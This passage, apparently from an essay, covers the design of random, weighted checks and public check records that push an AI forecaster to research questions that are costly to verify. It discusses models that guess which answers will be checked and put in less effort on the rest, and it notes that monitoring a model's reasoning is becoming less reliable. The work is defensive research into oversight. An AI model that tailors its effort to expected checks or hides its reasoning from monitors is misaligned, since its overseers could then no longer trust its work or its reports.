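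The sponsor therefore has to give the costly questions a real chance of being checked. Suppose a cheap check costs $10 and a costly one $1,000. The original plan costs $2,000, while checking 200 questions drawn at random from all 10,000 would cost about $180,000. A compromise is to check 180 cheap questions and 20 costly ones, for $21,800. Each costly question then has a 0.22% chance of being checked, and a multiplier of 450 restores its effective weight to 1. Payments on those 20 questions will vary greatly, but a risk-neutral forecaster has a reason to research every question, even if it can tell the two groups apart.

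Finding out whether the AI did the research costs more. With 20 costly checks, the standard error of its average score on them is about 0.045, almost as large as the 0.05 that research adds. It would take 64 checks, costing $64,000, for the gain to reach two standard errors. The scheme cannot cover questions that nobody can ever settle.

A public record of completed checks helps if forecasters doubt that the sponsor will carry them out. A forecaster that gives a promised check only a 50% chance acts as if the multiplier were half as large. The record should include questions that the sponsor drew for checking but failed to settle. If the sponsor settles only half of the costly questions it draws, it has to divide their scores by the probability that a question is drawn and settled, not just drawn.

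A record of past checks can also show that the draw is biased. If the first five checks all came from the tenth of the questions that are cheapest to check, a forecaster could be nearly certain that the sponsor was avoiding the rest, since a uniform draw would produce that result only once in 100,000 times. The record therefore strengthens the incentive only if the sponsor has checked some questions that are expensive to check. A model that treats the test as possibly staged may also treat the record as possibly fake.

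Telling the model that any answer may be checked takes almost no effort, and in peralice's experiment a single sentence made a large difference to Fable 5.2. But if the sponsor never checks the questions that are expensive to check, the statement is false, and a model that learns this from training or from the public record has no reason to believe it.

Sponsors could also read a model's reasoning for signs that it is guessing which answers count, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that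 make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. A forecaster could presumably also judge how likely a check is without writing that down.

A more direct test is to vary what the sponsor tells the model about checking. The sponsor randomly divides similar questions into two groups, truthfully tells the model that it will check every answer in one group and none in the other, and compares the amount of research and the forecasts. Over enough questions, a systematic difference would show that the model responds to expected checks, even before any outcome is known. If the sponsor wants to be able to settle a few questions from the second group later, it must instead promise only that those answers won't affect the model's reward. The test could miss a model that ignores announcements and relies on its own guesses about what will be checked, so the sponsor should also announce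 nothing for some questions and compare the model's effort on those that are cheap to check with its effort on those that are expensive to check.
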